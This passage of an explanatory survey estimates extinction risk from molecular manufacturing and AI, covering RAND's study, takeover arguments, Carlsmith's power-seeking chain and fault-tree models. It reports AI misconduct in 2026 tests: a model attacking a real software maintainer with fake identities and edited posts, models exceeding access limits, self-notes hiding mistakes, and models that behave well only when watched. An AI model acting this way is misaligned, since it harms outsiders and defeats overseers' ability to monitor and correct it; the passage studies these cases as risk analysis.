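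Pamlin and Armstrong write that the chance of every path to the technology failing is very small, whereas Snodin puts feasibility at about 50%. Moving from near certainty to 50% would only halve the total, and the third factor can vary far more. With a 50% chance of feasibility and a median date of 2110, the chance of arrival by about the end of the century is roughly 25%. The 0.01% estimate then implies a chance of about 1 in 2,500 that arrival leads to extinction or permanent collapse. The 2008 Oxford poll gave medians of 5% for extinction through nanotechnology weapons and 0.5% through a nanotechnology accident. The 5% figure implies a chance of about 1 in 5 that arrival leads to extinction through weapons.

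The two estimates differ by a factor of about 500, and no experiment on atoms or proteins can narrow the gap, because the disagreement is about how people would use the technology. The lower figure fits better with Pamlin and Armstrong's account of how a war might lead to extinction, which requires a collapse, a failure to recover and then some further disaster. A one-in-five chance of extinction if the technology arrives would make sense only if people soon built weapons that could hunt down survivors everywhere, or replicators that no defence could stop. Such weapons may be possible, but nobody has given a good reason to expect them in one case out of five.

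### How AI changes the estimate

Snodin's 16% for transformative AI by 2040 dates from 2022, and AI has advanced very quickly since then. Replacing it with 80% and keeping the other numbers the same raises the chance that AI brings the technology by 2040 from 3% to 16%. The 40% should probably rise too, because AI that arrived early in the period would have more years to work on the problem.

AI is likely to help develop molecular manufacturing, because designing molecular machines requires predicting how molecules fold and fit together. AI systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, already do part of that work. A more capable system might search through millions of designs and find an approach that the field's few researchers have missed.

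But AI can't make an impossible machine possible, so if there is a 50% chance that the technology is feasible, the chance that it arrives can't exceed 50%. Researchers would also have to build each generation of tools in the laboratory before using it to build the next, and experiments take time even when the designs are good. The 40% is the least certain of Snodin's three numbers, because it depends on how much of the delay comes from a shortage of ideas rather than from slow physical work.

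Faster progress would also remove one of Snodin's main reasons for calm. Without AI, Snodin expects universities and companies to work visibly for many years before anyone has a molecular factory, which would give governments time to agree on rules. An AI-led programme might give much less warning. A molecular factory might in turn bring transformative AI sooner by making better and cheaper computers.

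### Why later surveys mostly left it out

Most surveys and forecasting tournaments since 2008 have not asked about molecular manufacturing separately. The organisers have seldom explained why, but part of the reason is probably that researchers and companies had moved away from Drexler's version of nanotechnology. When the US Congress passed a nanotechnology bill in 2003, it changed a planned study of molecular manufacturing into one of "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules arrange themselves without guidance. An industry spokesman quoted in Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT* said that neither scientists nor, in the end, Congress had any interest in "Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions".

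*Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, a profile written for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that the lack of investment also made the question seem less urgent. Few people could answer it well. Snodin estimated that the effective altruism community, which pays for much of the research on extinction, had the equivalent of at most half a full-time person thinking about the subject in the five years before 2022.

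Survey organisers probably also dropped molecular manufacturing because of AI. Snodin's figures suggest that if the technology arrives in the next few decades, AI will more likely than not have come first. A forecaster asked about extinction caused by AI may therefore already have included deaths from weapons that an AI system designed and a molecular factory built. Without a separate question about nanotechnology, nobody can tell how much of an AI forecast depends on molecular factories, which may be impossible to build.

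## Artificial intelligence: routes to extinction and the behaviour of current systems

Researchers can test AI systems, which they cannot do with molecular factories. But they can test only today's systems, and most of the fear is about much more capable ones. Any estimate of the risk therefore has to combine what researchers have observed with arguments about how a future AI could kill everyone, either because people used it to do so or because it escaped their control.

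### People using AI to kill

AI could make weapons easier to build, for example by giving an attacker a virologist's skills through a chatbot. It could also make wars more likely. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, worry that states competing to build the most capable AI might let AI make decisions about nuclear weapons, which would leave people less time to correct a mistake in a crisis. AI capabilities are harder to measure than missile arsenals, so two rivals could each believe they were ahead and expect to win a war. A state might even strike first if it feared that its rival's AI would soon locate its submarines or design a perfect missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat such plans even if a superintelligence had devised them. But a government could still start a war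 because it wrongly feared that they would work.

Such a war would probably leave survivors. The few people who want everyone dead would have to hunt down those survivors after destroying the society they relied on for their own supplies. Misuse of AI is therefore much more likely to cause a global catastrophe than human extinction.

### AI systems escaping control

According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), AI systems would have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown before people could lose control of them. Axios cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which judged that today's systems could not cause humanity to lose control.

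That could change quickly if AI speeds up AI research. Companies already rely on AI to write much of the code for new systems. If each generation helped build a better one in less time, the result might be what researchers call an intelligence explosion, and people might have little time to notice and fix problems.

People could also lose control gradually, without any system disobeying them. Grey and Segerie (2025) call this a systemic risk in *The AI Risk Spectrum*. Governments and companies might hand over more and more work and decisions to AI until people could no longer take them back. That could be an existential catastrophe, but humanity might survive it, so it adds less to the risk of extinction.

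### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the American research organisation RAND examined whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes the method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They then tried to disprove it with scenarios involving nuclear war, pathogens and changes to the climate.

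They found no plausible way for an AI to cause human extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, the explosions wouldn't reach everyone, because people are too numerous and spread out. There are too few warheads to contaminate all usable farmland. Fires in the places with the most fuel would put less ash into the air than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs.

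Pathogens looked more dangerous. The team concluded that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone it reached, and that an AI could spread it around the world quickly. The main obstacle, as for a human attacker, was that some communities would isolate themselves, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. An AI with robots might be able to keep attacking those communities after society collapsed. According to the extracts in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the team could not tell whether this was a likely route to extinction and did not rule it out.

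The RAND team thought people could survive even greatly accelerated warming from carbon dioxide, if necessary by moving to the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them could make the planet uninhabitable. The team called this a true extinction threat that might refute its hypothesis, although it was unclear what an AI would contribute.

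Vermeer points out that people make more than 300 million tonnes of plastic every year, but making 300 million tonnes of these gases would be harder than that comparison suggests. Doing so within ten years would take an industry producing 30 million tonnes a year, and somebody would have to hide both the factories and the gas from governments that monitor the air.

An attacker could also combine methods. If nuclear weapons destroyed the places where people had survived a pandemic, the pathogen would not need to be so lethal.

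RAND concluded that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the aim of doing so, control over important physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping it, and the ability to keep running without them. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

Today's AI depends on power stations, mines and chip factories that people operate, so a pandemic that killed enough of those workers would almost certainly shut it down too. An AI that needed to keep working towards some goal would therefore have a strong reason not to kill everyone until robots could replace them.

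Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI that had taken control would have billions of years to finish killing everyone. It could order some people to kill others, or trick a small group into making weapons. This answers RAND's practical obstacles well, but only for an AI that has already taken control. It also implies that extinction in the coming decades is less likely than loss of control. If an AI took over in 2050 and waited a century before killing anyone, there would have been an existential catastrophe by 2100 but no extinction.

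RAND's first requirement, the aim of causing extinction, is also disputable. People have unintentionally wiped out many species by taking over their habitat. If machines already controlled industry, they might do the same to people by covering the Earth with power stations and computers. RAND's conclusion that extinction would have to be deliberate applies to the three methods it studied, all of which start in a world that people still run.

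### The case for near-certain doom

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expect AI to cause extinction as a side effect in this way. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone on Earth will die.

The argument starts from how companies train AI. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until a system's outputs score well, rather than writing goals into it, and nobody can reliably read its goals from those numbers. Many different goals could produce the same good behaviour in training, so the system may end up with one that nobody intended. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which gave people desires that helped their ancestors survive and have children. People now satisfy those desires with artificial sweeteners and sex using contraception.

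Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more energy and materials, so a superintelligence would have a reason to take the resources that people need to live. It would also have a reason to stop people from switching it off or building a rival. Yudkowsky and Soares do not think they have to explain exactly how it would win, because someone who plays chess against a far better player can predict that they will lose without knowing the moves. People could not learn from the first failure, because it would kill everyone.

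Critics have objected to most of these steps. In a review of the book, the philosopher William MacAskill argued that the comparison with evolution is weak because developers can choose what a system learns from, test it in many situations and retrain it. He also argued that a system with slightly wrong values would not necessarily try to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a system may pass every test while it is too weak to take over, then behave differently once it is strong enough.

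Clara Collier, reviewing the book in the magazine *Asterisk*, pointed out that this answer relies on a sudden leap in ability, which the book gives little reason to expect. If abilities grow step by step, developers can learn from the failures of systems that are too weak to kill everyone. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts there will be such a leap, partly because improvements tend to get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Rendall and colleagues, who take the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously, think Thorstad's paper may be one of the two strongest arguments against it.

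The chess comparison also has a weakness, because chess players start with equal pieces, whereas people now control nearly all the world's factories, weapons and power supplies. A strong chess player can lose to a weak one who starts with enough extra pieces. However, people could give away much of their advantage by putting AI in charge of those things because it runs them better.

The best-supported part of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is that training can produce behaviour nobody intended, which the incidents of 2026 confirm. But for extinction to be nearly certain, it must also be true that a superintelligence's goals would be incompatible with human survival, that it would overpower everyone, and that no earlier failure would teach people how to prevent this. They support these claims mostly with analogies and an invented story, which make the danger plausible but not nearly certain.

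Someone who accepts the whole argument still has to estimate the chance that anyone will build a superintelligence this way in the coming decades. If that chance is 50%, and building one would make extinction 95% likely, the chance of extinction by this route is about 48%. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to prevent anyone from building one. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the same institute propose a treaty that would halt dangerous advances but leave people free to use today's safe applications.

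### How quickly AI is improving

METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase each year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. This progress rules out one reason for calm given in Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* (2025), which argued that language models no longer showed the exponential improvement of 2022 and 2023.

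If this continued for another year, the horizon would be about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. It would reach 10,000 hours, about five years of one person's work, in a little over two and a half years.

That projection is limited evidence about extinction. METR's tasks mostly involve software, and the 27-hour figure comes from tasks whose answers can be checked. A model's horizon is the length of task at which it fails half the time. Running a secret chemical industry would involve years of physical work, with no test to show whether each step had succeeded. Even so, the trend makes it unwise to assume that the planning ability needed for loss of control is many decades away.

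### The attack on a software project

The clearest case of an AI system acting against people's wishes comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026 it asked seven models to break into a simulated computer network and find protected information. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, models took 19 unauthorised actions on the real internet, aimed at real people and organisations, in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

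In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project unrelated to the test. It then created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that several attempts had failed only narrowly and because people were alert.

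The test conditions made such behaviour more likely. AISI had given the models internet access, switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks and not told the models to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made it appear that no permitted solution existed. But the model also attacked outsiders in some runs where it had what it needed to solve the task properly.

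AISI researchers then replayed the incident in a simulation (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*). They edited the notes from which the model resumed its work, adding up to 16 statements that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. With all 16 in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack, or prepared to, in all 25 runs. Yet when the researchers asked it directly, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person. Adding a section that told it not to attack worked much better, but the model still attacked in three of 25 runs.

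Mythos 5 often justified the attack by stating that the maintainer was simulated, and its reasons for thinking so were often bad. For example, it treated a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was fake, although many human programmers keep such files. Every clearly invalid reason that Järviniemi and colleagues found supported the conclusion that let the model carry on. They suspect that training had rewarded models for finishing tasks even when their reasoning was wrong, but they didn't know enough about Anthropic's training to confirm this.

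To find out whether other models would do the same, they tested eight of them in 100 simulated scenarios. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it did not, the main reason stated in its written reasoning.

| Model | Developer | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
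| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

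GPT-5.5's score of zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's because it mainly reflects what GPT-5.5 expected to be able to do. The low rates for Anthropic's newer models are also hard to interpret, because they recognised much more often than Mythos 5 that somebody might be testing their conduct. GPT-6 Astra's rate is uncertain because the model stated in 89% of its runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated, so it might act differently in a real situation.

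### Incidents elsewhere

The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google and the Chinese company Moonshot AI all disclosed undesired behaviour by AI agents in 2026. It is difficult to say how common such behaviour is. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models broke into outsiders' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

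Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no case as serious as the four already identified, a rate of one in 120 million. But most of those transcripts probably gave a model no opportunity to break into anything. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, and found three of the four cases, or one in 47,000. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 acted against outsiders in about one in five runs. These figures don't measure how often AI systems in general misbehave, because each depends on how hard the task was and what the model was able to do.

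Milder misconduct seems to be more common. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes models that used a software flaw to run commands on someone else's server, submitted real forms, reached data that should have required payment or a token, and got around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic does not say how often this happened, but says the cases it found had minimal real-world impact.

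Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The model had been working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and Anthropic thinks it was making up sample text rather than trying to deceive anyone. The police system marked the tip as spam. Anthropic took more than two months to discover the tip, a delay the police called unacceptable.

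In September, OpenAI published six incidents of its own, but warned that they do not show how often its models misbehave, as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. In one of them, OpenAI found while training GPT-5.6 Sol that 2.15% of the summaries the model wrote for its own later use included instructions to hide mistakes or misconduct. The figure for the newer GPT-6 Astra was 0.27%, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*. That is about an eighth of the earlier rate, but a model that improves in one respect can get worse in another. In AISI's scenarios, GPT-6 Astra attacked outsiders more than four times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol.

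### How a believer and a sceptic read the same incident

An unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during internal testing. Some researchers saw this as a security failure that better containment would prevent. Others saw it as evidence that developers cannot yet train models to avoid pursuing unintended goals, according to dpa-AFX's *AI Safety Debate Intensifies After OpenAI Model Breached Hugging Face Systems* (2026).

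Someone who already expects AI to cause extinction can find a lot of support in the attack on the software project. Mythos 5 could say that the attack would harm a real person, and it attacked anyway. It also deceived people without being told to, because deception helped with its task. Several models held back mainly because of practical obstacles, which more capable systems may overcome. The improvement in newer models may only mean they are better at recognising a test.

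A sceptic can point to other facts in the same reports. AISI had removed the usual filters and given the model a very hard task, sometimes with faulty instructions. A direct order not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 replays. The model was trying to finish its assigned work, and AISI found no attempt to break out of the test environment. One careful maintainer defeated the plan, and the developer released better-behaved models within months.

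Both readings fit the evidence, because we learn much more from the incident about whether AI systems disobey than about whether disobedience could end in extinction. Suppose the believer puts the chance that very capable systems will seriously disobey at 90%, and the chance that this would lead to extinction at 50%, for a total of 45%. The sceptic puts these chances at 30% and 1%, for a total of 0.3%. After the incidents of 2026, the believer might raise the first number to 97% and the sceptic to 90%. They would then almost agree about disobedience, but their totals would be 48.5% and 0.9%, still more than a factor of 50 apart.

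The incidents do provide some evidence about the second number. Mythos 5 kept trying after its first attempts failed, invented identities and left instructions that later runs of the test found and used. Persistence, deception and cooperation between systems would all help an AI take control. But Mythos 5 could not deceive one maintainer into accepting its code. The plans that RAND studied would require an AI to deceive many people for years, run factories and survive without human help, and no incident has tested whether an AI can do those things.

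Other observations would change the second number more. The sceptic would have a strong reason to raise it if a system kept pursuing a goal of its own after its task had ended, or secured the money and computers to run without its developer. The believer would have a reason to lower it if misconduct in situations that models did not recognise as tests kept falling as the models became more capable.

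## Models that multiply the steps to catastrophe

The believer and the sceptic each multiplied two probabilities to estimate the chance that AI causes extinction. Some researchers divide the path to catastrophe into more steps, because it is easier to judge whether companies will want to build a certain kind of AI than whether AI will end the world. For three steps A, B and C, the rule is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

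The vertical bar means "given that". Anyone estimating a conditional probability has to assume that the earlier steps have happened, which can change the answer a lot. A house is very unlikely to burn down this year, but much more likely to if its kitchen is already on fire.

### Six premises about AI that seeks power

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) uses this method to estimate the chance that AI systems permanently take power from people by 2070. Carlsmith, a philosopher then working at Open Philanthropy, considered what he calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. They outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power over people would help those plans.

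| Premise (each assumes the ones above it) | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and together do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
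| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith thought it would be very hard to build a system that never seeks power, whatever the conditions. But developers only need a system that behaves well in the conditions it actually meets, and tests should expose many bad systems unless those systems hide their aims. He therefore put only a 40% probability on safe systems being difficult to build. He expected failures that did less than a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, to come first. He thought people might respond to them in time, but he doubted that every company and government would be careful.

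The 5% is a probability of existential catastrophe, not of extinction. If half of such takeovers led to extinction by 2070, the chance of extinction by this route would be about 2.7%.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the estimate to more than 10%. Faster progress in AI can explain only part of the increase. Even if APS systems were certain to be feasible by 2070, the other five probabilities would multiply to 7.9%, so he must also have raised his probability for at least one later step.

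The estimate is sensitive to small changes in the inputs. Carlsmith got a product of about 1% using low values for the premises and about 40% using high ones. Beard and colleagues warn that multiplying the ends of ranges exaggerates the uncertainty, because the inputs are unlikely to all be extreme at once. Their warning applies less here than it would to unrelated inputs, because someone who is too optimistic about one premise is probably too optimistic about others.

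### What other people made of the same premises

Twelve reviewers gave estimates. Their totals ranged from 0.00002%, or one in five million, to more than 77%, with a median of just under 3%. Superforecasters working with the company Good Judgment later rated the same premises, finishing in May 2023. The table compares their medians with the original estimate and with two reviewers who disagreed strongly, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and the philosopher David Thorstad.

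| Premise | Original estimate | Superforecasters | Kokotajlo | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems feasible by 2070 | 65% | 80% | 77% | 75% |
| Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 90% | 20% |
| Safe ones much harder to build | 40% | 58% | 75% | 0.1% |
| Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 90% | 30% |
| Permanent loss of power | 40% | 5% | 95% | 0.5% |
| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 98% | 98% |
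| Product of the six | 5% | 0.2% | 44% | 0.00002% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 1% | 65% | 0.00002% |

Splitting the estimate into steps makes the disagreements easier to find. Thorstad was slightly more confident than Carlsmith that APS systems would be feasible. They differed mainly because Thorstad thought it extremely unlikely that safe systems would be much harder to build, or that a trillion-dollar disaster would grow into a permanent takeover. Those two answers account for a factor of 32,000 in the total gap of about 230,000 between their estimates.

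The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith that people would build APS systems and that these would be hard to make safe. Their numbers imply a 10% chance that such systems do a trillion dollars of damage by 2070. If that happened, they gave only a 5% chance that it would lead to humans permanently losing power, while Carlsmith gave 40%. They also doubted that such a loss would be an existential catastrophe. That is partly a value judgement, because it depends on how good a future run by AI systems could be, and no forecasting record shows who is right about that.

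### Does a longer list give a lower number?

Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to 44%, yet he put the overall risk at 65%. One reason he gave for caution about the method was the "multiple-stage fallacy", Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for dividing an event into many steps, giving each a moderate probability and then trusting the small product.

The error can arise in two ways. People may be reluctant to give any step a very high probability. If someone never goes above 80%, a story split into three steps can have a probability of at most 51%, but the same story split into ten steps can have at most 11%. People may also estimate a later step without fully taking into account that the earlier ones have happened. If AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, safety tests, laws and early warnings have all failed, and a forecaster should expect less from them afterwards.

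The superforecasters' overall estimate of 1% was also higher than the product of their answers, 0.2%. This is weaker evidence of the fallacy, because their figures are medians. Beard and colleagues point out that combining a group's median answers to separate questions can give a very different result from the group's median answer to the whole question.

Carlsmith replied that a short list can mislead too, by hiding how many things have to happen. He also tried three premises, giving them 65%, 35% and 20%. The product was still about 5%, although he admitted that he was by then used to thinking in terms of six premises. Nate Soares, another reviewer, gave his own three premises 85%, 95% and 95%, for a product of about 77%. Their estimates differ by a factor of 17 even with the same number of steps, so most of their disagreement must be about AI.

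Another objection is that the chain counts only one route to catastrophe. Carlsmith agreed that this makes his estimate a lower bound. He would have added a percentage point or two for routes such as someone building a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He also left out catastrophes in which people misuse AI or AI does harm without seeking power.

Soares went further and argued that survival, rather than catastrophe, needs many things to go right. With six steps that each have a probability of 80%, the probability of catastrophe is 26% if catastrophe requires all six, but 74% if survival does.

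The right structure depends on whether people can recover from a failure. If they can withdraw a dangerous system after its first serious attack, catastrophe requires a series of failures and Carlsmith's structure fits. If the first failure of a superintelligence would kill everyone, Soares's fits better. In the 2026 attack on a software project, one maintainer's refusal was enough to stop the plan. This suggests that people can recover from failures of today's systems, but it is weak evidence about a system that could overpower everyone.

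### Fault trees and Bayesian networks

Fault trees are a standard way for engineers to include several routes to a disaster. They start with the disaster and work backwards to the failures that could cause it, joining failures with "and" if all of them have to happen and with "or" if one is enough. A 1975 study of nuclear reactors was the first to use fault trees on a large scale, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026).

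Suppose a company has a dangerous AI model. The model will do serious harm if the company's tests miss the danger and its monitoring also misses it, or if thieves steal the model. The tests and the monitoring each have a 10% chance of missing the danger, and the chance of theft is 2%. If the two checks fail independently, both fail 10% × 10% = 1% of the time. Adding theft gives

1 − (1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.02) ≈ 3%

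But the checks may share a weakness. Suppose one dangerous AI model in ten can detect when people are watching and behaves well until they stop.

| Kind of model | Share of models | Tests miss it | Monitoring misses it | Both miss it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can tell when people are watching | 10% | 82% | 82% | 67% |
| Cannot tell | 90% | 2% | 2% | 0.04% |
| All dangerous models | 100% | 10% | 10% | 6.8% |

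Each check still fails 10% of the time, but both now fail together 6.8% of the time instead of 1%. Including theft, the total rises from 3% to 8.6%. Fouchier's estimate for laboratory escapes had the same problem.

A Bayesian network makes the shared cause explicit. The modeller draws an arrow from "can tell when people are watching" to each of the two checks and writes down how likely each check is to fail if the model can tell and if it can't. The network can also be updated with new evidence. If the company learns that its tests missed a dangerous model, the chance that the model can tell when people are watching rises from 10% to 82%, and the chance that monitoring will miss it too rises from 10% to 68%.

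Modelling how quantities depend on one another requires more numbers. Five quantities form ten pairs that could be related, and ten quantities form 45. Most current models of AI risk assume independence, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. Beard and colleagues rate Bayesian networks above fault trees for rigour, but warn that when evidence is scarce the results depend heavily on the modeller's starting assumptions. As of their 2020 review, nobody had used such a network to study existential risk directly.

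### The chance that the analysis is wrong

Every calculation of this kind gives the probability of catastrophe on the assumption that the analysis is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what happens when it might not be. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the analysis is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose that a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. You think there is one chance in a thousand that the report contains a serious flaw, and that if it does, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. Your estimate should then be

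0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

That is one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

One chance in a thousand of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that if every biomedical journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, between one paper in 1,000 and one in 100 would be retracted. The flaw may be in the theory, in how a model applies it, or in the arithmetic. In 1954 American physicists expected a hydrogen bomb test to release four to eight megatons of energy, but it released 15 because their model neglected the contribution of one form of lithium.

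The more steps a model has, the more likely it is to contain a mistake. A safety analysis for an American particle collider estimated a risk of less than two in a billion per year that the collider would produce a form of matter that could destroy the Earth. The estimate depended on about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the reported risk.

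The formula raises some of the smallest estimates in the debate about extinction and pandemics. Fouchier put the yearly chance that a laboratory starts a pandemic below one in 33 billion. If there is one chance in a thousand that his analysis is flawed, and the true risk is then Lipsitch and Inglesby's lower figure of one in 10,000, the combined risk is about one in 10 million, more than 3,000 times Fouchier's figure. Someone who accepts Thorstad's reasoning but allows a 1% chance that Carlsmith's 5% is right instead should put the risk at about 0.05%, or 2,500 times Thorstad's figure.

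Allowing for the chance that an analysis is flawed hardly changes a moderate estimate. If there is a 10% chance that the analysis behind a 5% estimate is flawed, and the true risk is then anywhere from zero to 20%, the combined figure is between 4.5% and 6.5%. Estimates near certainty fall more. If an argument puts the risk of extinction at 99%, but there is a 10% chance that it is flawed and the true risk is 5%, the combined figure is about 90%.

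The weak point is P(X | not A), the chance of catastrophe if the analysis is flawed, which is usually a guess. For the one-in-a-billion report, changing that guess from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the total to two in a billion. A flaw in a safety argument does not make the thing dangerous, so this term deserves much weight only if there is a plausible way for the catastrophe to happen. Engineered pathogens and advanced AI meet that condition better than most things. Ord and colleagues add that a second, independent argument for safety can greatly reduce the risk of error, because both arguments would have to fail.

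### What recent models of AI risk can estimate

Researchers at the organisation SaferAI have begun to apply these engineering methods to AI. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, complain that published estimates often ignore how one step affects the next. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, propose choosing a specific scenario and estimating

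yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Righetti's model of the lone attacker has much the same form, with deaths in place of money. If AI raised each of the four factors by only 20%, the expected loss would roughly double.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack. In seven of them, the AI systems available in October 2025 raised expected losses. The increase was largest for attacks by amateurs who send deceptive emails. No single factor explained the increase across all the scenarios.

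These results are rough. Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI in one scenario, ransomware attacks on smaller businesses, and AI models playing the part of experts supplied the other estimates. Both groups assessed the ransomware scenario, and the humans' estimates of the increase in risk were in some cases more than ten times the AI models' estimates. In two scenarios, the estimates implied that AI lowers the risk, partly because the AI models gave narrower ranges than the baseline had. The team calls its results illustrative and advises against using the exact numbers for decisions. AI has also improved greatly since October 2025.

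Even so, people can check a cyberattack model within a few years, which they cannot do for the final step of an extinction model. If the cyberattack model predicts that losses will rise tenfold and they do not, something in it is wrong.

The SaferAI method is unsuited to estimating extinction risk for other reasons too. It covers about the next 12 months and favours scenarios that resemble past attacks. Murray and colleagues chose detail over breadth, so the method does not produce a figure for total risk. They expect it to underestimate losses when a few very rare events cause most of the damage. Extinction is the most extreme event of this kind, and they recommend modelling such events separately.

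Nuclear engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail, but nobody has a comparable list for a general-purpose AI system. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues argue in *Dark Speculation* (2025) that catastrophes must be described before anyone can assign them probabilities. They propose that one team write detailed scenarios and that insurance underwriters then estimate how likely and how costly each would be. The US government already asks insurers to do part of this for terrorism. In one exercise, insurers had to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta.

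That process could uncover dangers that nobody had considered, but the probabilities in an extinction scenario would still be somebody's personal judgement. Insurers can work out the cost of the Atlanta bomb from what they know about property, wages and medical bills, but they have no similar knowledge of whether an AI system could take over a country's industry or whether scattered survivors could hold out against it.

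## Judgements of individual scholars and surveys of experts

Some scholars estimate the overall probability without multiplying the probabilities of separate steps. They weigh what they know about the dangers and give the number that seems right to them.

### Leslie, Bostrom and Rees

The philosopher John Leslie gave one of the first such estimates in *The End of the World* (1996). After reviewing the dangers one by one and allowing for the doomsday argument, he put the chance that humanity would die out within five centuries at about 30%, or about 7% a century if the risk is constant. He considered a 70% chance of survival encouraging. He had no formula for deriving his estimate from the list of dangers.

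Bostrom wrote in his 2002 paper that it would be misguided to put the probability of existential disaster below 25%, and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. Besides particular dangers, he considered indirect evidence, such as the lack of any sign of extraterrestrial civilisations, which might mean that few civilisations last long. He set no deadline, so his 25% does not give a probability for the coming decades.

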